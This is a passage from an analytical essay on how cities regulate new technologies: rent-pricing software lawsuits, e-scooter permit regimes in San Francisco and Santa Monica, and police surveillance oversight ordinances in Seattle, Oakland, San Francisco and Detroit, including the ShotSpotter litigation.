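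Tenants have begun to use these laws too. In July and August 2026 they sued landlords or software companies in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. Morgan Lewis warns that liability may be easier to prove under the new laws than under antitrust law. Under Berkeley's ordinance, a landlord who used banned software for 100 apartments over a year could owe up to $1.2 million in penalties. Sums like that can attract lawyers who will work for a share of the award, so tenants don't have to raise the money first. Several of these cases also use facts that came out in earlier lawsuits against RealPage, which saves the tenants some of the cost of uncovering them.

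A state law doesn't protect residents from this kind of challenge. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of the state's law on rent-setting software at RealPage's request. The judge held that the software's recommendations are commercial speech and that the provision probably restricts them too broadly, but called the decision a "close call". New York wants the court to reconsider and RealPage opposes this, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but if appeals courts adopted its reasoning, RealPage could use one precedent against many cities, much as Galanter's carmaker hoped to do.

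## Whether permission before launch moves the cost: e-scooters

Uber and Lyft usually had customers in a city before it had rules for them, so officials and objectors had to work to catch up with services already in use. Requiring permission before launch might shift more of the work to the firm. Rental e-scooters are a useful test because companies put them on the streets of several American cities without asking permission, and many of those cities began requiring permits within about a year.

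### Launching first in Santa Monica

Bird, a start-up run by Travis VanderZanden, began renting out scooters in Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. After the public complained, code enforcement officers, police and licensing staff investigated, and Bird repeatedly refused to comply with their citations, according to the City of Santa Monica's *City Attorney Files Criminal Complaint Against Illegal Business Operations by Bird Rides* (2017). The city attorney filed a criminal complaint with nine misdemeanour counts against Bird and VanderZanden, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. In February 2018 they accepted a plea agreement, and Bird agreed to pay $300,000.

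The day before, Bird had announced that it had raised $15 million and that customers had taken more than 250,000 rides, as the radio station KCRW pointed out. The penalty was 2% of the new money, or a little under $1.20 a ride. That was a real expense when a ten-minute ride cost $2.50, but investors could cover it, and Bird had gained five months of customers. The company was open about its approach. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Shared mobility devices* (2023) quotes its chief executive, VanderZanden, as saying, "Where there's no laws, that's where we go in."

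A permit system didn't stop every firm from launching without permission. Wheels, which rented out electric bikes, operated illegally in Santa Monica from February to June 2019. It too paid $300,000, but not until 2021, when it already had a permit, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Shared Mobility Company Wheels Settles Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2021).

### San Francisco clears its pavements

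Several companies put hundreds of scooters on San Francisco's streets in March 2018. The city impounded more than 500 that were blocking pavements or badly parked. On 24 April its board of supervisors unanimously passed a law requiring permits, and the companies had until 4 June to remove their scooters. After that they faced a fine of $100 per scooter per day, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018). A company with 400 scooters would have owed $40,000 a day, exceeding Bird's Santa Monica penalty within eight days. A company that stayed would also have lost its chance of a permit.

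Twelve companies competed for up to five permits. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) granted two, to Scoot and Skip, for 625 scooters each. It refused Bird, Hopr, Jump, Lime, Lyft, Ofo, Razor, Ridecell, Spin and Uscooters, according to the local site Funcheap. In *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, the agency's director, Reiskin (2018), wrote that the two winners had the strongest plans for safety and disabled access, including locks that would fix each parked scooter to a rack or post. He criticised some other applicants for giving non-riders no chance to comment.

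The illegal launches counted against the companies that had taken part. Bird's refusal letter, in SFMTA's *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program Application* (2018), mentions 169 impounded scooters and five violations. Lime appealed, but a hearing officer upheld the city's decision to refuse it a permit in February 2019. BloombergQuint's *Prominent Scooter Startups Locked Out of San Francisco* (2018) reported that Santa Monica approved some of the same companies on the day San Francisco refused them.

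### What the permit made the companies pay for

The terms below come from SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Program Permit Application* for the 2018 pilot. The right-hand column lists what someone else still had to do.

| Step | What the company had to do | What others still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Pay $5,000, with no refund, and submit detailed plans | Staff reviewed more than 800 pages over three months |
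| Receiving a permit | Pay $25,000 a year | Staff ran the programme and met the companies every two weeks |
| Covering damage | Deposit $10,000 and repay the city's costs within 30 days | The city had to find the damage and send a bill |
| Insurance | Insure the city as well as itself, and protect it against claims | An injured person had to bring a claim |
| Sharing data | Send the city each scooter's location | Staff checked the data, and riders gave up some privacy |
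| Parking | Remove a badly parked scooter within an hour of notice | Somebody had to notice it and report it |
| Keeping the permit | Report after three, six and twelve months | Residents had to attend another meeting to comment |

Some cities charge for each vehicle, but San Francisco charged a flat annual fee, which came to $40 a scooter for a full fleet of 625. Twelve application fees and two annual fees brought in $110,000, which might pay for one official for a year. The city had to review the applications, defend its decisions in three appeals and send out inspectors, so taxpayers may well have covered part of the cost.

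The fees were small compared with the companies' other costs. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Scoot and Skip reported 1,719 scooters lost or stolen and another 374 damaged beyond repair, according to SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation*. If each scooter had cost only $300, the losses would have exceeded $600,000, while the two companies paid $80,000 in fees and deposits.

The permit therefore mainly made companies compete on how well they would behave. The city had wanted locks since the spring, and by early 2019 both companies had fitted them to every scooter. Pedestrians didn't have to report scooters with locks as often.

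### What pedestrians still had to do

SFMTA received 1,912 complaints about scooters in April and May 2018, before permits. In the first four and a half months of the pilot it received 693, so the monthly average fell from about 956 to 154. Complaints fell partly because there were fewer scooters. The city had estimated around 1,250 in spring 2018, while an average of 617 were on the streets at 8 a.m. in February 2019. But monthly complaints per scooter also fell, from roughly 0.76 in the spring to 0.11 that February.

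Those figures probably make the permit system look better than it was. February was rainy and people rode less. In *Next Steps of the Scooter Program*, SFMTA had also asked the public to complain directly to the companies, and its count covers only complaints that reached the city. Other evidence suggests that parking did improve. Citations began to fall in December, when the locks arrived, and most people who rated parking at a public meeting in April thought it had improved since December.

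The improvement did not keep up with the growth in riding. From July 2021 to October 2022, San Francisco received 9,465 complaints over 2.6 million trips (SFMTA, 2022), or one for every 278 trips, compared with one for every 350 in the pilot. However, city staff had taken on more of the work of finding problems. They issued 14,539 citations in that period, more than the number of complaints, whereas the pilot had nearly four parking complaints for each parking citation.

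SFist's *City Extends Lime, Spin Permits But Doesn't Address Widespread Complaints* (2026) reports that complaints against Lime rose from about 5,000 in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025. Lime's ridership more than doubled over the same period, so its riders may have been parking about as well as before. But a wheelchair user still has to get past every blocked pavement, however many riders park well. If each complaint takes five minutes, 11,000 of them amount to more than 900 hours of unpaid work.

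Reporting a scooter is hardest for the people who most need to do it. SF311, the city's complaints line, asks callers to give the company, the scooter's number, the time, the place and a description of the rider whenever possible. A blind person who has just tripped over a scooter can't see most of that. The company's one-hour deadline starts only when the city notifies it, so somebody has usually encountered the scooter already.

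### The companies ask the state for help

Bird, Lyft and Uber tried to escape local scooter rules in California much as ride-hailing companies had in other states. In 2019 they supported AB 1112, a bill that would have replaced many local rules with a statewide framework. According to Shift Magazine (2019), they argued that a patchwork of ordinances would confuse riders. In a letter published by the City of San Diego (2019), a city official replied that each city should be able to decide for itself, even if it wanted an outright ban.

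The civil liberties group EFF (2019) supported the bill because cities were demanding trip data that could expose where individual riders had been. Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy group, agreed that cities shouldn't share personal data but wanted the public to have anonymous data on accidents. The permit's data rules made companies easier to supervise but put riders' privacy at risk, so even people who distrusted the companies could object to the rules.

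The bill stalled that summer (Brasuell, 2019, *Statewide Scooter Bill Falls Short in California*) and died the next year. In 2020 the legislature passed nearly the opposite, AB 1286, which bars a scooter company from operating in any city or county until it has a permit or agreement there, and requires the locality to adopt rules on parking, operation and maintenance first. The law also requires at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident. Cities can add stricter rules that don't conflict with the law.

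So a state can protect a local veto as well as remove it. Timing may be one reason scooters turned out differently from ride-hailing. By 2019 California's largest cities already had scooter rules to defend, while ride-hailing companies had often gone to the state before a city had settled on rules for them.

### Two ways to seek redress

Permits came too late to help people who had already had trouble on the pavements, and didn't compensate them. In January 2019 four disabled people, represented by Disability Rights California and a private law firm, sued San Diego and several scooter companies. One plaintiff, Alex Montoya, was born without his right leg and both arms.

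The companies were out of the case within a year or so. The plaintiffs had argued that federal disability law required the companies to keep pavements accessible, but in January 2020 the judge ruled that a pavement is not a "place of public accommodation" for which they were responsible. The case against the city continued, but in March 2021 the judge refused to order immediate changes, partly because the plaintiffs had waited nearly two years to ask and had shown inconvenience rather than irreparable injury. He also twice refused to let them sue on behalf of all disabled residents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Montoya v. City of San Diego*.

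The plaintiffs settled in February 2022, three years after filing. San Diego promised that its contractor would spend more hours each day moving and impounding badly parked scooters, and that hotels would receive leaflets on the rules. Disability Rights California's *Montoya et al. v. City of San Diego et al* lists no compensation for the plaintiffs among the terms. The group does link the lawsuit to earlier changes, including the city's first scooter ordinances and its decision to hire the contractor, which would mean the plaintiffs gained more before the settlement than from it.

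The advocacy group and the law firm did the plaintiffs' legal work, and the city had to defend itself. According to NBC San Diego's *San Diego Sues E-Scooter Operators Over Safety Liability*, San Diego then sued six scooter companies to make them cover its costs because they had promised, when they got permission to operate, to protect the city against claims. Such a promise can shift costs from taxpayers to companies, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who can't win against the city or the companies. In a similar case in Oakland, the companies again dropped out and the city paid $50,000 in legal fees, according to Top Class Actions.

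The other route was insurance. California's 2020 law covered injuries the company caused, such as when a badly maintained scooter broke, but not injuries to a pedestrian knocked down by a careless rider. Riders' own home or car insurance usually didn't cover those either. The California Council of the Blind sponsored a bill, AB 371, to fill this gap. An earlier version required $100,000 of coverage per incident. The version the governor signed in September 2022 requires $10,000, plus $1,000 for damage to equipment such as a wheelchair.

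More than forty organisations opposed the bill, including Bird, Lime, cycling groups and the cities of Oakland and Santa Monica, according to the California Senate Committee on Insurance's *Shared Mobility Devices* (2022). They argued that riders would be more careless if somebody else paid for the harm, and that the cost could end popular bike-share schemes. These worries are reasonable, but Lime already provided far more cover in Europe, where its German policy paid up to €15 million per injured person. A $10,000 payment would probably cover only part of an American hospital bill for a broken hip.

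The insurance requirement took effect in July 2023, nearly six years after Bird's launch and about two years after the bill first appeared. The California Legislature's *AB-371 Shared mobility devices* (2022) allows companies to pass the cost on to riders, who are at least the people creating the risk. The law also requires a sign in Braille and raised letters on each scooter, so that a blind person can find out whom to call. The state's insurance department must report by 31 December 2026 on whether the coverage is adequate.

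The lawsuit and the law would both have been unlikely without a proxy group. Each took longer than the about seven months San Francisco needed to remove every unpermitted scooter, run a competition and begin a supervised pilot.

### Paris votes

Paris already licensed its scooters, under contracts with three companies, Dott, Lime and Tier, for 15,000 of them. On 2 April 2023 the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, who wanted to get rid of the scooters, asked residents to vote for or against them. About 89% of those who took part voted against them. Turnout was 7.46% (Walt, 2023), so fewer than 7% of registered voters chose a ban.

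The companies offered free rides on the day to encourage voting. They had also asked for online voting, hoping to reach people aged 18 to 24, according to Travel Tomorrow. Sylvain Maillard, a member of parliament for Paris, called the vote a fiasco that sacrificed the young, and complained that it offered no middle option between keeping the scooters and removing them all.

DW reported that Parisians and visitors took about 20 million scooter trips in 2022, or 55,000 a day. Yet only about 11,000 people voted to keep the scooters, while about 92,000 voted to remove them. In this case, the diffuse group that failed to turn out was the firms' customers. Many were presumably tourists or too young to vote, and others may have liked the service without caring enough to go to a polling station. Voting in person also took more effort than Uber had asked of its riders, which was little more than a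 click.

The vote was only advisory, but the city let the contracts expire at the end of August and the ban began the next day, though residents could still ride their own scooters. Opponents of the rental companies did not need a lawsuit or a large campaign fund, because the mayor was on their side, the city paid for the ballot and the contracts had an end date. Without those advantages, 92,000 annoyed people might have remained unorganized.

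### Did money win?

Bird filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2023, less than four months after the Paris ban took effect. It could not make enough money in the cities where it operated. The bankruptcy doesn't prove that a well-funded firm can lose to residents, because Bird wasn't one of the three companies that Paris expelled. Bird had also used its money to get around a local refusal. After San Francisco turned it down, it bought Scoot, one of the two companies the city had chosen, as Planetizen's *Scooter 'Redlining' Raises Questions in San Francisco* noted. By 2022 the city listed "Bird (Scoot)" with permission for up to 1,500 scooters.

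Lime is better evidence for the critics of piecemeal approval. It lost its bid for a San Francisco permit in 2018 and lost its appeal, but was operating there by the end of 2019. Only Lime and Spin applied when the city invited applications in 2024, according to Axios' *San Francisco grants Lime and Spin new operating permits* (2024). KQED's *SF's E-Scooter Complaints Have More Than Doubled* reported that the transport board unanimously agreed in May 2026 to extend their permits for up to two more years without a new application. Each company may now run 3,250 scooters, more than five times as many as either 2018 winner could run at the start of the pilot.

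The city could be demanding in 2018 because it had ten other companies to choose from. With two companies, it can threaten to have fewer scooters or none, but that would upset many riders. It has also come to rely on the companies, and in 2026 it asked them to add up to 500 vehicles to help with crowds at major events. A firm needs permission before it launches, but its renewal may get much less scrutiny than its original application.

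Some cities keep pressure on firms by considering their records elsewhere. The 2025 rules in Tucson, Arizona, exclude any applicant that has had a scooter licence revoked in the United States within two years. This turns one of the advantages Galanter attributes to repeat players into a disadvantage, because a firm that loses its licence in one city can be barred from others.

Bird's bankruptcy also shows the risk of relying on a company's promise to pay. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company, and a city it promised to protect can then recover only what the company's insurers and remaining assets can cover. A cash deposit is safer, though San Francisco's $10,000 would have covered little of the cost of a serious injury.

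### How far the lesson applies to AI

Scooters suit a permit system unusually well because anyone can see one blocking a pavement, the company's name is on it, and a city worker can remove it. The city can also count them. In three months of morning checks, it found Scoot and Skip each over their limit only twice.

Robotaxis are similar in most of these respects. They are easy to see and count, and a city could require location data and a quick response when one blocks a road. But cities often lack the legal power to issue the permit, which is why proposals such as New York's local opt-in matter.

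Licence plate readers differ more from e-scooters. A driver may notice the camera but can't see who searches for their car, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that misuse is rare. A permit would have to require the police or the vendor to publish search records and pay someone independent to check them. The deployment is also harder to reverse. A city can take down a camera in an afternoon, but that won't retrieve data that other police departments have already copied.

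Permission before launch matters most for a data center, because a city can't impound one as it can a scooter. Once the data center is built, the council can fine the owner or limit the noise, but it has probably lost its best chance to refuse the project.

Smaller places would also struggle to copy San Francisco's process, which took several officials three months and produced individual refusal letters. A town of 60,000 might have one planner to spare. It could charge applicants for an outside reviewer, but the fee could discourage small companies more than large ones and leave the town choosing between companies the size of Lime and Spin.

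## Whether a required hearing gives affected people power: surveillance ordinances

A surveillance oversight ordinance requires the police to justify a gunshot detector or license plate reader before they buy it, and gives residents a formal chance to object. Supporters think this gives residents some power over the decision. Some opponents of surveillance think it mainly helps the police, who can say afterwards that the public had a chance to object.

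Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these ordinances in 2016. By about 2022, more than 20 places had one, according to law professor Vincent Southerland in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. That is a tiny fraction of American local governments, so most people who object to a police camera have no such procedure.

### From inventory to lawsuit

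The process often starts with an inventory, because a council can't oversee systems it doesn't know about. San Francisco's law, passed in June 2019, gave city departments until the end of August to list the surveillance technology they already had.

A department that wants to buy or keep a system writes an impact report and a use policy, the two documents in the ACLU's model. For a license plate reader, the report might say that the cameras will photograph every passing car. The policy might let officers search the records only during a criminal investigation and require them to delete everything else after 30 days.

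In a few cities an advisory body reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, which the council can ignore without saying why. Residents comment at a public hearing and the council votes. The ordinances in Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco give the council a test, such as whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Seattle's ordinance sets no test, which makes it harder to argue that the council decided wrongly.

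After approval, the department reports regularly on how it used the system, who received the data, what it cost and what complaints it received. The ACLU's model ordinance requires another hearing on each annual report, after which the council can tighten the policy or end the system's use. Residents who think the city has skipped a step may be able to sue.

Cities have changed these steps in ways that matter a good deal to objectors.

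| | ACLU model | San Francisco | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 21 days before a hearing | 30 days before the board considers the policy | 14 days before any required hearing or meeting |
| Systems already in use | Must stop if the council hasn't approved them within 180 days | May continue until the board decides | Need approval when the city extends or expands the contract, an appeals court held in 2025 |
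| Who can sue | Anyone | People affected by a violation, if the city doesn't fix it within 30 days of written notice | The ordinance gives nobody an explicit right |

### What came to light in Seattle

Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because only those four had an advisory body like the one in the ACLU's model. The UCLA Law Review published a later version of the study as *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023). The evidence came from news reports, public records and conversations with people involved in the process. These sources can show how an ordinance affected a particular dispute, but not how often the police drop a plan because they expect a hostile hearing, since they rarely announce what they decided not to request. Southerland also wants to end police surveillance altogether, and so sets a demanding standard for success.

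Seattle passed its first surveillance ordinance in 2013, after activists discovered that the police had acquired two drones, thirty waterfront cameras and a network that could track phones downtown. Several months later, a local activist found that the police had not submitted any technology to the council for review. In 2016, reporters revealed that officers had secretly bought Geofeedia, software that monitors social media posts and shows the locations of the people posting them. The council passed a stricter ordinance the following year.

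The new law revealed at least one system that even a member of Seattle's advisory group hadn't known about. To manage traffic, the city's transport department was tracking cars and people by picking up signals from their wifi devices, but the public didn't know how much the city could see.

In 2020 a resident's records request showed that a police detective had been using facial recognition software from Clearview AI, which the department had never declared under the ordinance. Investigators concluded that the detective had acquired it alone, and the department issued a reprimand. Civil liberties groups then used the episode to campaign for a ban, which the surrounding county adopted in 2021. The resident would presumably have found the same records without the ordinance, but the ordinance made it plain that the detective had broken a rule, which probably made the discovery harder for officials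 to dismiss.

All four cities have banned particular police technologies. Southerland also counts as benefits the withdrawal of a grant for cameras in Oakland's Chinatown and a fall in the use of cell-tracking equipment. But apart from the bans, there was "scant evidence" that the ordinances had been central to stopping police surveillance. By 2021, Seattle had not rejected any technology that went through its review. Perhaps the police asked only for systems they expected to get, or the reviews improved the policies enough to satisfy the council. Still, Seattle's record is close to the rubber-stamping that EFF warned about.

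### Volunteers who watch the police

In 2013, Brian Hofer went to Oakland's city hall to oppose a $10.9 million plan to link more than 700 cameras with plate readers, gunshot detectors and other equipment. He had no training in the subject and belonged to no group. The coalition that formed against the plan spent months explaining it to residents and councillors, and in 2014 the council confined the system to the port and airport. Hofer later chaired the city's Privacy Advisory Commission and co-authored five Bay Area ordinances. An ordinary resident can therefore become a repeat player, in Galanter's sense, without a firm's backing or much money. But it took Hofer years of work, and few towns can count on having someone like him.

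Oakland's volunteer commissioners began reviewing the police department's plate readers under the ordinance in March 2019 and took nearly two years to reach a recommendation. They advised the council to prohibit the readers for two years, largely because the police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests for data or given the council annual reports. The commission also found that the police kept plate records for two years, although most searches took place within 48 hours of the photograph. It could identify only one case in which a reader had been instrumental in solving a crime.

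The police kept using the readers. In 2021 Hofer sued the city under the ordinance's private right of action, and complained that the volunteers had no access to the raw data needed to check what the police told them. Without such access, an advisory body can ask good questions for two years and still have to either accept the department's figures or go to court.

The volunteers also have a lot to read. Two of Seattle's policy files ran to 327 and 353 pages, and reading both at two minutes a page would take almost 23 hours. The members of Seattle's advisory group are unpaid, as are the nine members of Oakland's commission. Three of the Seattle group's seven seats were empty when Southerland checked. Two of the four remaining members worked for non-profits concerned with civil liberties and racial justice, so those groups' donors may in effect have been paying for some of the city's oversight.

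San Francisco leaves surveillance review mostly to officials, who are paid to attend. Southerland found that one member of the city's eight-member surveillance board came from outside the government. By 2025, every member was a city employee, according to the city's auditors.

### San Francisco falls behind its own law

Those officials have also had trouble keeping up. In October 2025, the San Francisco Controller's Office reported in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* that 31 technologies in use since before the 2019 law still had no approved policy. The police had 22 of them, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

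Departments were supposed to propose policies for all their existing systems by December 2019. The city's board of supervisors did not adopt its first policy until July 2021, and by August 2024 the city had 53. At that pace, the remaining 31 would take nearly two more years.

The city had assigned one full-time employee to run the process, because the committee in charge received no extra money for it. That employee had to follow the same steps for a device that counts park visitors as for a drone that can recognise faces. San Jose, which reserves its fullest reviews for riskier systems, had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

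The delay had little effect on the departments, because they can keep using an older system while its paperwork is unfinished. The ACLU's deadline would have given the police a reason to finish, and without it, San Francisco residents have to apply that pressure themselves.

No single office checks whether departments comply. Departments report their own emergency uses of unapproved technology and investigate complaints against themselves. The police filed two of six emergency reports late, one by 45 days. The auditors thought the delays had reasonable explanations, such as confusion about whether the law covered one incident, but nobody had been responsible for noticing that the reports were late.

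The ordinance also does not cover many technologies used by the sheriff and the district attorney. California prevents cities from interfering with the two offices' investigations, and on that basis they have exempted 48 technologies, including facial recognition software, nearly as many as the 53 for which the city had adopted policies.

**Proposition E**

In March 2024 San Francisco voters loosened the law further by passing Proposition E. Mayor London Breed had put it on the ballot, and the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen was among its donors. The measure lets the police install public security cameras with only their chief's authorisation. It also exempts body cameras and drones used in vehicle pursuits, even if officers run the drone video through facial recognition software.

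A broader provision lets the police use almost any new surveillance technology for up to a year before they propose a policy, and then keep using it until the board decides. They used to need approval before they could start, as under local opt-in.

Proposition E was meant to cut paperwork so that the police could work more efficiently, and most voters agreed. This complicates the idea that oversight ordinances give power to "residents", because the people who voted for the measure were residents too. The people the police watch most closely may have felt differently, but a citywide vote gives their opinions no extra weight.

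San Diego's ordinance took longer to win, and the city loosened it within two years. Residents learned in 2019 that thousands of new streetlights contained cameras, which the police had begun to use. TRUST SD, a coalition of community groups and volunteers, campaigned for an ordinance and a privacy board, and the council gave both initial approval in November 2020. Southerland reported in early 2022 that procedural hurdles and local politics had stalled the law, and the council adopted it later that year. The city then gave itself more time to review the systems it already had, and in early 2024 the council amended the ordinance to exempt some technologies. Volunteers who had spent about three years winning the law had to return to defend it.

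### Detroit's fourteen days

Detroit's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that reports the location of apparent gunshots, in parts of two precincts in 2020. The city's surveillance ordinance took effect in June 2021. It requires the police to publish a report on a surveillance technology at least 14 days before any required meeting about buying it, so that residents can read the report before they speak.

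In 2022 the police wanted to extend the first contract for $1.5 million and spend $7 million on a second one that would expand the system to at least ten more areas, according to Michigan Public (2022). A council committee had the requests on its agenda in June, July and September, but no report appeared. On 12 September the council's president asked for one. The police chief supplied it two days later, but the city did not post it online until 28 September, the day after the council approved the extension. On 11 October the council approved the expansion by five to four.

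Five residents and the Boggs Center, a local non-profit, sued in November to cancel both contracts. Two legal non-profits, the Detroit Justice Center and the Sugar Law Center, represented them with a private firm, Schulz Law. The city argued that the ordinance didn't apply, because Detroit had already approved the same technology in 2020. Its chief lawyer, Charles Raimi, also said the council could have shown "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approved the contract, according to BridgeDetroit.

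Judge David Allen dismissed the case in 2023. Allen thought the residents had the right to sue and praised them for doing so, but found that the city had given enough notice of the expansion. From 28 September to 11 October is 14 days, counting both dates. Nancy Parker, one of the residents' lawyers, replied that the ordinance requires 14 days before the public discussion, not just before the vote. The difference matters because, by the time of the vote, residents had already spent a summer asking questions without the document that was supposed to inform them.

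**The residents win, perhaps**

On 9 October 2025, in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled two to one that Detroit had broken its own surveillance ordinance. Judge Brock Swartzle wrote that an earlier approval counts only if the council gave it under the ordinance, so both contracts needed the full process. The court found that the city had repeatedly violated the notice rule, but it rejected the residents' other complaint, that the report contained too little information.

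The court didn't cancel the contracts, however, and said it was "not at all clear that there is any remedy". The contracts themselves didn't appear to conflict with the ordinance, and the police had held meetings with residents that summer. But the rules were clear and detailed, and the court thought enforcing them might require strict compliance. It left the trial court to decide whether there was a remedy and to consider the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that the work was largely done.

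The city argued that residents had acted too late and should have done so after the first missed notice, in June 2022. But the council hadn't approved anything by then, and a group that sued would have needed lawyers ready to litigate over a committee meeting.

The residents also came close to losing their right to sue. Because the ordinance doesn't say who can sue, they had to show that the violation affected them differently from everyone else in Detroit. Swartzle accepted that it did, since the microphones covered only some areas and several plaintiffs lived in one of them. Judge Kelly (2025), dissenting in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, saw no real difference between ShotSpotter and a person who hears a shot and calls the police. Kelly thought residents of the covered areas had no special injury, because people from other precincts visit those areas too and the city could extend the system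 to any neighbourhood.

Under Swartzle's reasoning, if the police put microphones in every neighbourhood at once, more people would be under surveillance, but it would be harder for any of them to show that they had been singled out. A private right of action would avoid this problem.

The city's new chief lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter, BridgeDetroit reported. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center saw a double standard, in which breaking a purchasing rule can get a city's contract cancelled unless the rule concerns public oversight. The appeals court discussed a 1958 case in which Michigan's highest court upheld a decision that a construction contract was invalid because the city had revised the job without letting the other bidders bid again. In the Sugar Law Center's *Detroit Officials Violated Citizens Input Over Surveillance Ordinance To Approve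 Shotspotter* (2025), Philo called the decision important but "more limited in scope than hoped for".

By then, 35 months had passed since the suit was filed. The residents' lawyers had argued in two courts and would have to return to the first to find out whether their clients had won anything. If the work to that point took 500 hours, a private client paying $300 an hour would have owed $150,000, more than most people would spend to get a report posted two weeks earlier.

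**The next vote**

The $7 million contract expired on 30 June 2026. By then, the police wanted to invite bids from ShotSpotter's competitors, which hadn't existed when Detroit first bought the system, and asked for a nine-month extension in the meantime (Warren, in *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026)). The mayor, Mary Sheffield, had voted against ShotSpotter as a council member in 2022.

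All three members of the Detroit City Council's public safety committee opposed extending the gunshot detection contract. On the day the contract ended, the full council approved the extension five to four, at a cost of about $2.1 million. *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech* (Dailey, 2026) reports that public comment lasted around two hours, even though the council had cut each speaker's time by more than half.

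Opponents had better evidence than in 2022. The company's own figures showed that police had responded to 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025. They recovered shell casings in just over 12% of cases and found witnesses in just over 2%. First responders gave aid to a victim in less than 1%, though that could still mean up to about 240 cases. In Detroit, some of the people who had benefited from the technology knew about the vote and came. One of them, Lakeisha Brooks, told the council that her seven-year-old son would have died without one of those alerts.

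Two council members had changed sides since the 2022 debate. James Tate, a past supporter, objected to the price and to the company's refusal to renegotiate it. Angela Whitfield-Calloway, who had opposed the expansion, voted for the extension. The lawsuit may have kept people discussing the subject, as an ACLU lawyer said in the Boggs Center's *Challenging City Decisions*, but its effect on the vote is hard to see. Opponents got a second chance because the contract was ending, which would have happened even without an ordinance.

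### The charge that hearings help the police

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that an oversight ordinance gives the police a list of steps to complete, after which they can answer any complaint by pointing out that the community was consulted. CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020) calls this kind of reform "pacification" because it directs opposition into a bureaucratic process that favours people willing to compromise with the police.

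The second part of the argument concerns time. In Vice's *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, Hamid Khan, the coalition's founder, and the organiser Pete White write that winning such a law diverts attention from more meaningful change. Volunteers who spend their evenings on a 353-page policy have less time to organise their neighbours. Khan and White also say the ACLU worked with the Los Angeles police on an early version of its model in 2015, without consulting the communities that surveillance had harmed.

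Southerland takes this seriously and supplies some of the best evidence for it. A backlash against wiretapping nearly led Congress to outlaw it, but in 1968 Congress passed a law that allowed it under strict conditions. Wiretapping then increased, Congress expanded the list of crimes that could justify it, and the privacy protections weakened. The secret court that reviews applications for foreign intelligence surveillance approved 99.97% of them between 1979 and 2012. Civilian boards that review complaints against the police have often been weak too. A 2014 study of the fifty largest police departments found only six boards with the power to discipline officers.

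These comparisons are imperfect because the intelligence court meets in secret and hears only from the government, while a council meeting is open to anyone who can get there. A very high approval rate may also mean that officials learn which requests not to make. But the wiretap law is a worrying precedent, because wiretapping grew even though the law's conditions were stricter than those in most surveillance ordinances.

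Southerland replies that opponents can use the process without believing in it. They can learn from a report about a system they didn't know existed, turn a broken rule into a scandal, and go to court if they have a right to sue. They can then use any of these to argue for a stricter rule, as happened with facial recognition in Seattle. Southerland calls this using the law as a "ratchet", and proposes amending the ordinances and giving more of the work to institutions whose interests match those of the people under surveillance. The article opens with a question from the organiser Mariame Kaba about which reforms "don't make it harder" to dismantle the system later.

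The two sides disagree mainly about what opponents would do without an ordinance. The coalition can point to New York, where public anger persuaded the police to give up a robot dog in 2021, without a council vote, after using it about half a dozen times. The police brought robot dogs back two years later. Oakland's residents also defeated most of the city's camera plan before they had an ordinance, and the commission they won afterwards spent almost two years on license plate readers that the police kept using.

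But a robot dog is easy to notice and film. Seattle's police bought Geofeedia in 2014, and the public found out two years later only because reporters uncovered it. The coalition's approach depends on somebody discovering the technology, because people can't organise against a system they've never heard of. Southerland's argument is stronger for hidden technology, at least where the police comply with the reporting rules.

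The objection is stronger once everyone knows about the system. Philo said that the Detroit case was not about whether ShotSpotter was good or bad. That was a sensible argument in court, since the ordinance regulates how the council decides, not what it decides. But six plaintiffs and three teams of lawyers spent nearly three years arguing over when the city should have posted a document. They might have ended the contract in 2022 or 2026 if they had put the same effort into persuading one more council member.

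### Which costs the ordinances moved

These laws save residents the most work at the beginning. If Dunwoody had had a working ordinance, Jason Hunyar could have read documents on a public website describing the cameras' purpose, cost and rules before filing any records requests. City staff would have written those documents at taxpayers' expense.

Residents may still need their own experts, because the department that wants the equipment also describes its risks. Parker called the Detroit police's report on plate readers "a joke" because it cited no civil liberties concerns. The annual reports contain summaries, so a resident who wants the underlying search logs may again have to file requests.

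Attending probably takes more time than before, because one system can come before an advisory body, a committee and the full council, and then return with each report. The requirement helped opponents of plate readers in Nashville, where police need the council's approval for certain technologies. Immigrants' rights groups, racial justice advocates and the police oversight board used it to keep a debate going for months in 2021, and the council repeatedly put off its vote. But these were organised groups. A parent with a job and no childcare may not be able to attend any of the hearings, even if there are three or four chances to speak instead of one.

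Two of the burdens are new. Somebody has to serve on the advisory body, usually without pay, and somebody has to make sure the city obeys the ordinance. Activists, volunteers and residents with free lawyers caught the police breaking the rules in Seattle in 2013, in Oakland and in Detroit. San Francisco's auditors did find that policies were missing, but not until six years after the law passed, and they can only recommend changes.

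The ordinances therefore help most where residents already have a proxy group or an advocate like Brian Hofer. Other towns would still get a published report, which could be of some use to a journalist or a sceptical council member. But if the police posted it a day after the vote, as Detroit's did in 2022, it isn't clear who in those towns would notice or what they could do about it.

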